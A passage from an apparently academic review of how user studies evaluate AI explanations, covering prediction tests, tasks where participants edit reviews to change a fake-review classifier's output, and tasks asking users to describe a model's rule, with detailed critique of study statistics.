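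On another item, the explanations failed. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labeled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," negative. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made the output positive. That rule applies only to sentences containing the word, so participants couldn't use it to predict the output once the word was replaced. LIME gave every word it listed a tiny score, so its scores gave participants no reason to expect the edits to matter. Only seven of 13 responses were correct.

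The second sentence is also barely English. Hase and Bansal generated the changes automatically, by replacing words with related ones, and they acknowledge that no real review would read like this. They defend the items because the model has to produce an output for any input, and they wanted to test whether people understood all its possible behavior. That is reasonable for someone studying the model, but less so for a moderator who will only see reviews that people write.

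### Their participants' ratings

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" In the counterfactual test, participants rated explanations and made predictions in the same round, so the researchers could check whether people predicted better when they had rated the explanation higher.

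Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model better when they rated its explanations higher. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They say they haven't shown that there is no relationship. If each step in rating went with a 5-point increase, which is near the top of both ranges, people would be about 15 points more accurate with an explanation rated 7 than with one rated 4. That is a bigger difference than any gain in the table.

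Ratings were also an inconsistent guide to which method helped participants predict the model. LIME had the highest average rating on both text and tabular data, but while its gain was the largest of any method on tabular data, it was close to zero on text. Composite had the second-highest rating on both, 4.47 on text and 5.10 on tabular, but gave no clear gain on either. Participants may have liked having more information without being able to use it.

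### Tests with images and with self-explanations

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) ran prediction tests on a model that answered questions about pictures, two years before Hase and Bansal's study. Each of the 280 crowd workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

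Workers who were told the model's answer after each of the first 50 images predicted its exact answer 51% of the time on the remaining 50, compared with 21% for workers who had no such feedback. The workers with feedback had picked up the model's habits, such as answering "no" to questions about rain whatever the image showed. Adding explanations, either heat maps or a chart of the model's confidence, made no significant difference, even when workers could see them during the test. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

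Colin and colleagues later found clearer benefits from heat maps, with a design that dealt with several of the earlier problems. They assigned each person to a single condition, which removed the order effect. Participants studied five images at a time, predicted the model's output on seven new ones without explanations, and did this three times. They could look back at the training images while predicting, to reduce the load on memory. One group saw heat maps unrelated to the model, in case any heat map made people pay more attention.

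The researchers recruited 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed their checks, and tested six attribution methods on three classifiers:

- A classifier told huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, participants who had seen heat maps from the best method predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for those who had seen none.
- Another sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. Three of the six methods helped, and the best third-round score was 86%, against 79% without explanations.
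- The last often confused two species of fox, and no method gave a significant improvement.

The irrelevant heat maps gave little or no benefit on any of the three, so the gains probably came from what the real ones showed.

Colin and colleagues think the fox result reflects a limit of feature attributions. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which properties of those parts mattered. A person can notice the snow when the map highlights the background, but if it highlights the ears of two similar foxes, the person still doesn't know whether their shape, size or color made the difference. The researchers found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is a correlation across three datasets, but it fits the results well, and a satisfaction rating could not have provided this diagnosis.

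More recent work applies prediction tests to self-explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapted counterfactual simulation for this purpose. Because participants can fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge, they were told to predict an output only if the explanation implied one, and otherwise to set the question aside.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer variations of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without the model's explanations to 63.4% with them. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest and uneven, and acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. The increase in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it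 is worrying if accuracy barely improved. In some cases, participants who had first predicted correctly changed their minds because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

The results also depended on how the researchers varied the questions. When they changed a word such as "all" to "some", participants were right 82% of the time without explanations, often because they assumed the model would repeat its first answer. That left little room for improvement. When GPT-3.5 wrote the variations, accuracy fell slightly with explanations, from 56% to 54%.

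### Whether prediction shows understanding

The original argument was that people who understand a model can predict it. It doesn't follow that correct predictions are a sign of understanding, though researchers usually want to treat them that way. Someone with a tide table can predict high water without knowing why the tide comes in.

People can predict a model's answers from surface cues without understanding how the model works. Workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study could predict the answer to "Is it raining?" without learning anything about how the model used the image. Participants in Hong and Roth's study could do well on some questions by repeating the first answer. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), about half of the most accurate predictors could not name the rule they were supposed to have learned.

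Careful test design can address much of this. Comparing accuracy with and without explanations removes the benefit of any cue people would have used anyway. Researchers can also choose test items on which a cue and the model's real rule lead to different predictions, as Hase and Bansal did when they made guessing the true label useless. At the booking site, they could include reviews that mention a spouse but contain no lavish praise. But this only works for cues the researchers have thought of, so a high score is most convincing when they already know a lot about the model.

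A low score is also hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues, whose explanations did not clearly improve prediction either, argue that predicting a model is too much to ask of people who have seen only a few examples. If nearly everyone is guessing, a good explanation will score no better than a useless one. But Colin and colleagues' participants learned to predict the husky classifier from 15 images, so a few examples can be enough when the rule is simple and the explanation makes it visible. People who cannot predict a more complicated model after 15 or 16 explained examples might still learn to do so after using it for a month.

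Arora and colleagues also object that prediction gives no credit for partial understanding, which is true of a single item but less true of a whole test. A moderator who knows only that mentions of a spouse count toward "fake" will be right more often than chance on reviews where that cue decides the output. With counterfactual items, testers can check this knowledge directly by removing the mention of a spouse and asking the moderator whether the output changes. The objection is stronger when most items depend on several cues at once, because knowing one may not improve the score.

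Defenders of prediction tests can accept that understanding involves more than prediction. Speith and colleagues treat predicting as one of six groups of abilities, alongside recognizing, assessing, intervening, explaining and designing, and argue that different people need different ones. Baer and colleagues call prediction a minimal requirement, because explanations that can't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

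That last claim is plausible for explanations meant to teach people how a model behaves in general, but too strong for explanations of single outputs. Suppose a classifier flags a hotel review and the explanation highlights the hotel's street address. A moderator can see that the address is a bad reason for the flag and overrule it, without being able to predict how the classifier will label the next review.

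## The case for asking users to edit inputs and change the output

A moderator who knows only that the booking site's classifier treats the word "husband" as evidence that a review is fake can't reliably predict its outputs, because each output also depends on the rest of the review. But the moderator can lower the classifier's confidence that a review is fake by deleting "husband" from it. Arora and colleagues want an editing task to detect this kind of partial knowledge.

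The arithmetic of a linear classifier shows why editing demands less. The classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

In the simplest version, the score is Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* appears in the review and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ is the word's weight, and *b* is a constant. The classifier outputs "fake" when the score is above zero. To predict the output, a user has to know whether the whole sum is positive. Deleting word *j* changes the score by −*w*ⱼ and leaves every other term the same, so to lower the score, the user only has to know that *w*ⱼ is positive. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, but someone who knows a few influential words can still make progress toward changing the output.

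Editing also allows finer measurement than prediction. When there are two possible outputs, someone guessing will predict about half of them correctly. With editing, researchers can record how much each edit lowers the model's confidence.

### An experiment with live access to the model

Arora and colleagues tested this idea on a linear classifier of hotel reviews and on one that used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that researchers often adapted to classify text. Both models are now old, so the study matters today mainly for its method.

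Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in a session of about 90 minutes. For every review, they first guessed whether the classifier had labeled it genuine or fake. They then saw the classifier's output and confidence, and had three minutes to change the output by editing the review. In training, highlights marked the words the explanation scored as important.

Three seconds after participants stopped typing, the screen showed the classifier's new output and confidence and, in training, new highlights. Someone who suspected that the classifier reacted to mentions of family members could delete one and see whether the output changed. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts over a session. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, by comparison, participants studied 16 examples that the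 researchers had chosen.

The highlights disappeared for the test reviews, but the live confidence score remained. A participant could succeed on them by remembering what they had learned from the highlights or by experimenting. The control groups had the same live score but never saw highlights, so any difference between them and the other groups should come from the explanations.

The researchers recruited 173 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and put about 25 in each of seven groups. Two groups worked with the linear classifier. One of them was a control group, and the other saw highlights that showed the classifier's own word weights. The remaining five groups worked with BERT:

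- a control group
- a group that saw highlights from LIME
- a group that saw highlights from integrated gradients
- a group that saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT
- a group that saw the imitation model's highlights and a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights toward each output

To build the imitation model, the researchers collected about 13,700 more reviews from TripAdvisor and trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's outputs on them. It matched BERT on 88.2% of the reviews. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so its highlights are a global explanation, which describes the classifier's general behavior. LIME and integrated gradients give local explanations, which score words separately for each review, so a word's score can differ between reviews.

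Participants earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each edit that flipped the classifier's output. The bonus for flips gave them a reason to rewrite reviews completely, so the researchers discarded submissions that changed or deleted too much of the original. They also read the edits and rejected any that altered the guest's experience of the hotel. Unlike a rating study, this one needed about $4,000 and a classifier that could respond to each participant within seconds.

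### From one edit to three measures

Arora and colleagues illustrate the task with a hotel review complaining about rude staff and a dusty room. The participant guessed "genuine", but the classifier labelled it "fake". The participant then changed "The rooms looked nice" to "The rooms were nice", and the classifier's confidence fell by 1.3 points to 96.8%.

That edit ignored the highlights, which marked "My" and "family". Suppose the participant next replaced "My family and I" with "We", and the confidence in "fake" fell to 45%. The output would flip to "genuine". The three measures would record this review as follows:

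- **Prediction accuracy** is the share of outputs that participants guess correctly. This guess was wrong.
- **Examples flipped** is the share of reviews on which participants change the output. The first edit didn't flip this one, but the second did.
- **Average confidence reduced** is how far the classifier's confidence in its original output falls, averaged over reviews. Here the fall was 1.3 points after the first edit and 53.1 after the second.

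The last measure counts progress that stops short of a flip, but it understates that progress when the classifier is very sure. Classifiers like these compute a score and convert it to a percentage along a curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The score is the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the confidence, and it is zero at 50%, where the output flips. The first edit lowered the score from 3.94 to 3.41, about a seventh of the way to a flip, but barely changed the confidence. If the classifier had started at 60%, the same change in score would have taken it to 47% and flipped the output. Reviews on which the classifier is very sure therefore add little to the average unless a participant comes close to flipping the output. This shouldn't bias comparisons between groups that edit the same reviews for the same classifier, but it makes the figures for BERT and the linear classifier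 hard to compare.

Arora and colleagues divided the participants in every group among five cohorts. All cohorts had the same training reviews, but each had its own test reviews, and some sets may have been harder than others. The researchers allowed for this with a mixed-effects model, which they fitted separately to each of the three measures:

*y* = β₀ + β(treatment) × *x*(treatment) + α(cohort) × *x*(cohort)

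Here *y* is the measure and β₀ is the baseline result without an explanation. The treatment variable is 1 for participants who saw a particular explanation and 0 for the control group, so β(treatment) estimates the effect of that explanation. The cohort term adjusts for how hard each cohort's reviews were. The model has no similar term for each participant, although some people are surely better editors than others. If the researchers entered every review as a separate observation, their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

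### Which explanations helped

The table shows the results for BERT. Prediction accuracy covers all 30 reviews because participants always guessed before seeing a review's highlights.

| Explanation during training | Prediction accuracy | Flipped in training | Flipped at test | Confidence reduced at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
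| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from the imitation model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights plus cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

Participants who had studied the cue words flipped the output for about three of their ten test reviews, compared with about one in the control group. The estimated gain from the mixed-effects model was 18.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.8 to 26.6. It would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

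No other group clearly beat the control group at test. The imitation model's weights alone raised flips by an estimated 7.3 points (−0.8 to 15.4) and the reduction in confidence by 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7). Arora and colleagues write that these weights helped at test as well as in training, but both intervals include zero. The results for LIME and integrated gradients are inconclusive. LIME could have lowered flips by as much as 12 points or raised them by nearly 4.

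The evidence that word weights helped participants reduce the linear classifier's confidence is suggestive at most. At test, participants who had seen the weights reduced it by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 in the control group. Arora and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.05) and present it as a main finding in their abstract. But their mixed-effects estimate is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 and p < 0.1. The two p-values probably come from different tests, since a 95% interval that includes zero normally goes with a p-value above 0.05. The mixed-effects estimate is better because it allows for differences between the sets of reviews.

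Some explanations helped participants much more in training than at test, when the explanations were no longer shown. Participants who saw the linear classifier's weights flipped the model's prediction on 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. At test, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. Integrated gradients also helped in training but made no clear difference at test. Evidently, people could follow the highlights as instructions without remembering much that they could use on another review. A study that showed the explanations throughout would not have revealed this.

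None of the explanations clearly improved prediction accuracy for either classifier. Participants given cue words were the best at editing reviews to change BERT's output, but they predicted its outputs slightly less accurately than the control group. This supports the argument from partial knowledge, since these participants had learned something about the classifier that didn't show in their predictions.

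However, the comparison is a little unfair to the prediction test. The accuracy figures include early guesses, made before participants had seen many explanations, which would dilute any later improvement. The estimated effect of the cue words on accuracy was −1.7 points, with an interval from −6.9 to 3.6, so a small gain is still possible.

### What participants did with the highlights

Editing also leaves a record of whether people use an explanation. Arora and colleagues counted how often participants changed the 20% of words highlighted most strongly in each review. Random edits would fall on these words about 20% of the time. Depending on the explanation, these words accounted for 32% to 49% of all deletions and substitutions, and for 43% to 67% of the first deletion or substitution in each review.

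Participants who saw LIME's highlights chose highlighted words for two-thirds of their first substitutions, the highest share in any group. Yet they flipped the model's prediction on the fewest test reviews of any BERT group, and changing the words LIME highlighted contributed less to the fall in the model's confidence than changing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation model. So LIME's poor result can't be explained by people ignoring its highlights. A low score on a prediction test wouldn't show whether people had ignored the explanation or had relied on it and focused on the wrong words.

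The 20% baseline is probably too low, though. People may have changed many of the highlighted words anyway, since few would start by editing a word like "the". A better baseline would have been how often the control group, which saw no highlights, edited the same words.

Participants who had the list of 40 cue words also used it. About one in five of their edits involved a word from the list. Cue words appeared in 17.1% of insertions during training and 18.2% at test, when participants had to recall the words from memory.

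### Whether a flip shows understanding

This success with remembered words may not show that participants understood the classifier. A participant who remembers that "bathroom" points toward "genuine" can add it to any review and lower the confidence without knowing how the classifier treats the rest of the text. The group with the cue list may have done better just because it knew which words to add.

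But the words on the list did influence the classifier, and participants had to apply them to unfamiliar reviews without changing the experience the guest described. For a linear classifier, the words and their weights are nearly all there is to know. BERT is more complicated, and a list drawn from a model that disagrees with it on about 12% of reviews can't describe it fully. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that these participants understood BERT as a whole, but not that they had learned some of its associations, which is all the argument for editing needs. To test for broader understanding, researchers could use reviews that contain none of the listed words and forbid participants from adding them.

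Another difficulty is that the cue list summarizes the classifier's behavior over thousands of reviews, while a LIME highlight concerns only one. The group with the list may have beaten the group with LIME because the word scores were better, because the list covered more reviews, or because a list is convenient to use. It is fairer to compare sets of highlights. In that comparison, the imitation model's weights led to more flips than LIME or integrated gradients, but not clearly more than no explanation. Another group could have studied a list of the words that LIME scored highest across many reviews.

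The result is still useful for deciding what to show users who need general knowledge of a classifier. A list of words that matter overall seems to teach these users more than highlights on 20 separate reviews. The result is less relevant to a moderator who wants to know why the classifier flagged a particular review.

Live access also allows people to succeed by trial and error. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), participants tried to match a target picture by adjusting the controls of a model that generates pictures, with live feedback. They matched 75% of the targets when each control governed a single property, such as size or position, but only 15% with another model in which every control changed several properties.

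Ross and colleagues also ran a test in which participants looked at example pictures and guessed how a control was set. The results didn't clearly separate the two models. In a version with curves instead of pictures, people scored higher on the model with the tangled controls, 81% against 65%. The researchers attribute this to flaws in the examples, some of which made the answer obvious for the tangled model.

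When participants in a related study couldn't work out what the controls did, many stopped trying to understand them and adjusted one after another while watching the match score. This was slow but sometimes worked, and one participant said it took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" at the same time.

In Arora and colleagues' experiment, trial and error can't explain why one group did better than another, because everyone had live access to the model. But it could hide a difference between groups. If people can find the influential words by trial and error in three minutes, a good explanation will add little to their score. The three measures also count a flip on the first attempt the same as a flip on the tenth. Researchers could separate what participants already know from what they find by trial and error by recording how far the model's confidence falls after the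 first edit, before participants have seen any response to their changes.

Flip rates also depend heavily on which edits the researchers allow. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to replace words in movie reviews until a classifier misjudged whether the review was positive or negative. The workers, who had live feedback and highlights, flipped 86% of the reviews when they could use any words and 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

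Other people then read the edited reviews and judged whether they were positive or negative. Only 58% of the flipped reviews still had their original sentiment, so the workers had followed the rules and flipped the classifier's output for about 28% of all the reviews. In the other 42% of flipped reviews, the classifier may have changed its output because the review's sentiment had changed. Arora and colleagues checked the edits themselves, but independent judges who don't know which explanation a participant saw would be a better safeguard.

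### Other manipulation tasks

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) had already tried a simpler version of the task in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, using a model that predicted monthly sales for the stores of Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. Their explanations covered predictions with unusually large errors. For each of the five most important inputs, the explanation gave the store's value, the range in which the model would have made a reasonable prediction, and whether sales rose or fell as that input increased. One store, for example, had 9,628 contract hours, and the reasonable range was 4,140 to 6,565.

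The study had 75 participants, of whom 44 saw explanations. Those 44 answered two prediction questions, about whether the model would make a large error, and one manipulation question, about how to change the inputs so that the error would no longer be large. They were right 84.1% of the time on prediction and 75.0% on manipulation. (The paper's conclusion gives 84.5% and 76.2%, which would fit 42 participants.)

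These scores are weak evidence that the explanations taught people about the model. There is no baseline, because the 31 people in the control group didn't get the same questions, which pilot users had found confusing without an explanation. The explanation also nearly stated the answer, since a participant could read in the table that contract hours should fall to between 4,140 and 6,565. Checking that people can read an explanation correctly is useful, but Lucic and colleagues asked only one manipulation question and didn't test whether anyone could apply what they had learned without an explanation.

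Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, included a control group. In their online game, participants chose a mixture of plants to feed a pack of aliens, and a model calculated from the mixture how much the pack grew or shrank. Over 12 rounds, participants tried to find mixtures that raised the model's output. One group regularly saw counterfactual explanations, which showed a mixture that would have worked better than their last choice. The control group saw only its past choices.

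Explanations helped in both of Kuhl and colleagues' experiments. In the first, growth depended on three plants, and nobody in the control group finished with more than the minimum of two aliens. The group with explanations improved steadily and identified the relevant plants more accurately. In the second, growth depended on only two plants. Explanations still led to larger packs, but the two groups were about equally good at naming the relevant plants.

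How well people can change the output can therefore differ from how well they know what drives it, just as editing and prediction results differed for BERT. However, the explanations in this game recommended a better input, so participants could improve by copying it. A test phase without explanations would have shown whether they had learned anything more general.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) is one of the few recent studies that use editing to compare explanations. It compares explanations that state a rule with those that show the weight of each attribute. Participants must change exactly one attribute of a case, "just enough" to reverse the AI's prediction. They do this 40 times, with an explanation for half of the cases, and never find out whether they succeeded.

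This design differs from Arora and colleagues' in two useful ways. It gives participants no feedback, so they can't search by trial and error. It also requires the smallest change that works, so they need to know how much an attribute affects the output as well as in which direction. The drawback is that participants can see the explanation while they edit, and if it is a rule that contains a threshold, they may be able to read from it exactly where to stop.

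### Editing the explanation instead of the input

Several newer studies let users change the explanation, usually to correct the model. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the explanation was a decision tree, a set of rules that branch on conditions such as whether a house is above a certain size. Forty-three participants worked on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. Some could only read the tree, while others could rewrite it, with or without help from the AI. The system then changed the model to follow the rewritten rules.

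Participants who had edited the rules were much better at predicting the model. For house prices, those who edited without AI help correctly predicted 82.5% of its outputs before they looked at the explanation, compared with 61.6% for those who could only read it. But the editors had partly written the model they were predicting, and one of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

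Editing also made the model less accurate on the kind of data it first learned from. Its accuracy on that data was 78.9% in the read-only group and 59.8% after unaided editing, although it rose on the data behind the guidelines participants had received. Because the groups ended up with different models, Chen and colleagues can't show that editing taught anyone about the original one. The approach makes most sense where an organization wants a model its staff can predict and can accept some loss of accuracy.

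In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) kept the classifier the same and found no clear benefit from letting users guide it. Their system, CHM-Corr++, identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of known examples. Users could choose which patches it considered and see how its answer changed. They then decided whether to accept its original answer. Across 1,400 decisions by 18 people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, accuracy was 73.57% when users could choose the patches and 72.68% when the explanation was fixed (p = 0.749).

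The classifier's responses to users' changes may sometimes have misled them. When the classifier was wrong and repeated its answer after a user redirected it, participants made the right decision only 52.55% of the time, compared with 65.43% when it switched to the correct answer. A classifier can give the same output after several edits because it is right or because it can't do any better, and participants had no sure way to tell which. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that most of the birds were well centered and easy to see, so redirecting the classifier often had little benefit.

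Other studies in this group collect only opinions. In *CafGa* (2025), people build their own feature attributions for a language model's output, and experts compare these with two automatic ones and choose the most helpful. In two text experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), some participants corrected a classifier's list of its five most important words. Their trust in the classifier and their estimates of its accuracy didn't differ significantly from those of participants who made no corrections.

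Honeycutt and colleagues told participants who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it, but the classifier never changed. Its accuracy stayed at 80% over three rounds, yet participants in every group thought it became more accurate. People can misjudge how a model responds even when they have watched it closely, so an editing task has to score the model's actual output.

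## The case for asking users to say how the model works

Suppose guests complain that the booking site is removing honest reviews, and its managers ask a moderator what makes the classifier flag a review. The moderator may be able to predict the classifier's outputs, or change them by editing a review, but still be unable to answer. The managers need a statement they can check and pass on to a developer, such as "it counts any mention of a spouse as a sign of a fake".

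Speith and colleagues call this ability explaining. They place it near the top of their six groups of abilities, on the same level as intervening, because it tends to be demanding. Someone who explains has to put what they know into words, while someone who intervenes only has to know what to change. Sullivan (2018), a philosopher, reports considerable agreement among epistemologists that understanding why something happens includes the ability to construct explanations.

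Not everyone needs to be able to explain how a model works. In Speith and colleagues' main example, a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. A hiring manager only needs to recognize what the ranking means in order to follow it. An auditor who checks whether the system is fair overall has to assess its statistics and predict that later outputs will also be fair. Speith and colleagues don't list explaining among this auditor's needs, but an auditor who finds a problem will almost always need to explain it, for example by writing that the system penalizes gaps in employment, so that the developer knows what to fix.

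A complete explanation would cover every part of the model and how the parts interact. Speith and colleagues regard such an explanation as equivalent to a design for the model. Researchers running user studies accept a partial explanation, usually of which features influence the output.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Asking people for an explanation can also correct their overconfidence. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran the 2002 experiment on everyday objects that Speith and colleagues cite. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question about the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. Rozenblit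 and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely reason people overestimate their understanding of a system is that they can name its parts and assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that they rarely practice explaining complicated things, so they seldom find out that they can't. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

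The wording of a rating may also contribute. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior, and "How does this work?" can refer to either. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has the same ambiguity. Someone might agree that they "understand how the software works" because they know which buttons to press.

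Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion in people using feature attributions. Participants played private lenders and studied a model that estimated a borrower's risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then rated it again after writing 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, and once more after answering eight questions about its predictions.

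| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing about the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing significantly lowered the self-ratings of people who had a moderator, but not of those working alone. Those working alone also spent less time writing (6.7 minutes on average, compared with 10.9). Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort. That is plausible, but the moderated participants came from a university mailing list and the others from a crowdsourcing site, and people may rate themselves more modestly when somebody is watching. The study also had no group that rated itself twice without writing in between.

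The final drop is easier to interpret because participants had just learned their scores. On average, they had answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. Chromik and colleagues did not score the written explanations, so their study measured how writing affects confidence but not how well people could describe the model.

### Three ways to ask for a description

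Researchers have scored users' descriptions of a model in three ways. Participants can write what they think the model uses, and coders then compare the text with the model's real rule. Participants can also mark each attribute in a list as relevant or irrelevant, or pick the true description from a set that includes false ones.

Free text gives participants no hints, so they are unlikely to be right by luck, but somebody has to interpret what they write. Lists are easy to score, but they can suggest answers that participants would never have thought of, and they make it easier to guess correctly. Random guessing gets about half of the relevant-or-irrelevant questions right, and about a quarter of the questions that offer four descriptions.

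All three protocols need a model whose rule the researchers already know. They can score a prediction just by running the model, but to score a description they must know what the model relies on. Otherwise, coders can't mark a free-text answer, and a supposedly false option might be true. If researchers took the answer from an explanation method, they would be grading participants against the thing they wanted to test. So they usually build the rule themselves, or train a model on artificial data and measure what it learned.

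With free text, two coders normally mark the answers independently, and researchers report how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers fall into one category, because the coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned codes at random in the same proportions. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, two coders sorted 200 descriptions into "correct", "incorrect" and "none". They agreed on 173, or 86.5%, and settled the other 27 by discussion. Most descriptions were incorrect, so the coders would have agreed on about 47% by chance, and kappa was (0.865 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.745. A high kappa means that the coders applied the same standard, but that standard may still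 be too strict or too lenient.

### Describing a rule the researchers invented

Baer and colleagues tested how accurate an explanation has to be before people can learn from it. Their 200 participants looked at line graphs and predicted whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. There was actually no AI; the researchers generated each line from random movements, then added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B at a random position, covering 15% of the line. The random movements produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed highlights to know where to look. The highlights marked a position without revealing whether it held a peak or a valley.

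Each participant saw highlights of only one quality level. The best highlights covered the added peak or valley exactly, apart from some noise that made them look realistic. For the other levels, the researchers shifted the highlights sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch overlapped with the peak or valley. Participants practiced on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback, a form of forward simulation. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

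Coders marked a description as correct if it named the localized peaks or valleys and incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend. They marked it as "none" if the participant found no pattern or described only the highlights.

| Correctness of highlights | Participants | Prediction accuracy | Correct description | Incorrect | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
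| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. People predicted clearly worse with the 70% and 55% highlights than with fully correct ones, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Descriptions also became much worse below 85%. Only 37 of the 200 participants named the true pattern, including just 14 of the 51 who saw fully correct highlights. Every group saw highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the best ones were better than none.

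In the 100% group, 12 of the 14 people who named the pattern could also use it, predicting at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly. But 11 of the 23 people who predicted that well didn't name the pattern. Nine of them described a wrong one and two gave none. They weren't just guessing, since someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. In the 85% group, naming the pattern was a poor guide to accuracy, as only eight of the 17 people who named it got at least 16 right.

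Some of the 11 may have known more than their description scores suggest. A participant who wrote that the AI looked for "a rising line" under the highlight might have been describing the first half of a peak, but coders would probably have marked this incorrect.

The coding also gave no credit for accurately describing what inaccurate highlights covered, because that part of the line had no bearing on the label. Baer and colleagues intended this. Real users want to know what drives the model, and a wrong explanation can leave them with a coherent account of the wrong feature.

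Many participants felt they understood a rule they couldn't state. On a question adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, 59% of participants in the 100% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but only 27% named the pattern. The figures were 40% and 8% in the 70% group, and 37% and 4% in the 55% group.

When the highlights were 100% correct, the correlations between prediction accuracy and the five rating questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most were close to zero. In the 70% and 55% groups, this is partly because nobody predicted more than 15 labels correctly, so accuracy varied little. That doesn't explain the 85% group, where some people predicted well. But with only 51 people in a group, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true value of about 0.25, so the contrast with the 100% group is tentative.

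### Choosing the attributes that matter

Baer and colleagues could be certain of the rule because they never trained a model. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did train one for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. The animals are made of blocks and differ in the position of one pair of legs. The researchers also made color and block shape partly predictive of the species.

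A classifier trained on such data might have ignored these clues, so Sixt and colleagues checked by changing one attribute at a time. The output flipped for 41.7% of pictures when they moved the legs, 7.1% when they changed the color, and 3.9% when they changed the blocks' shape. Each of these changes tended to push the output in a consistent direction. Changes to the background or the animal's posture also flipped some outputs, but in no consistent direction, so they counted both attributes as irrelevant.

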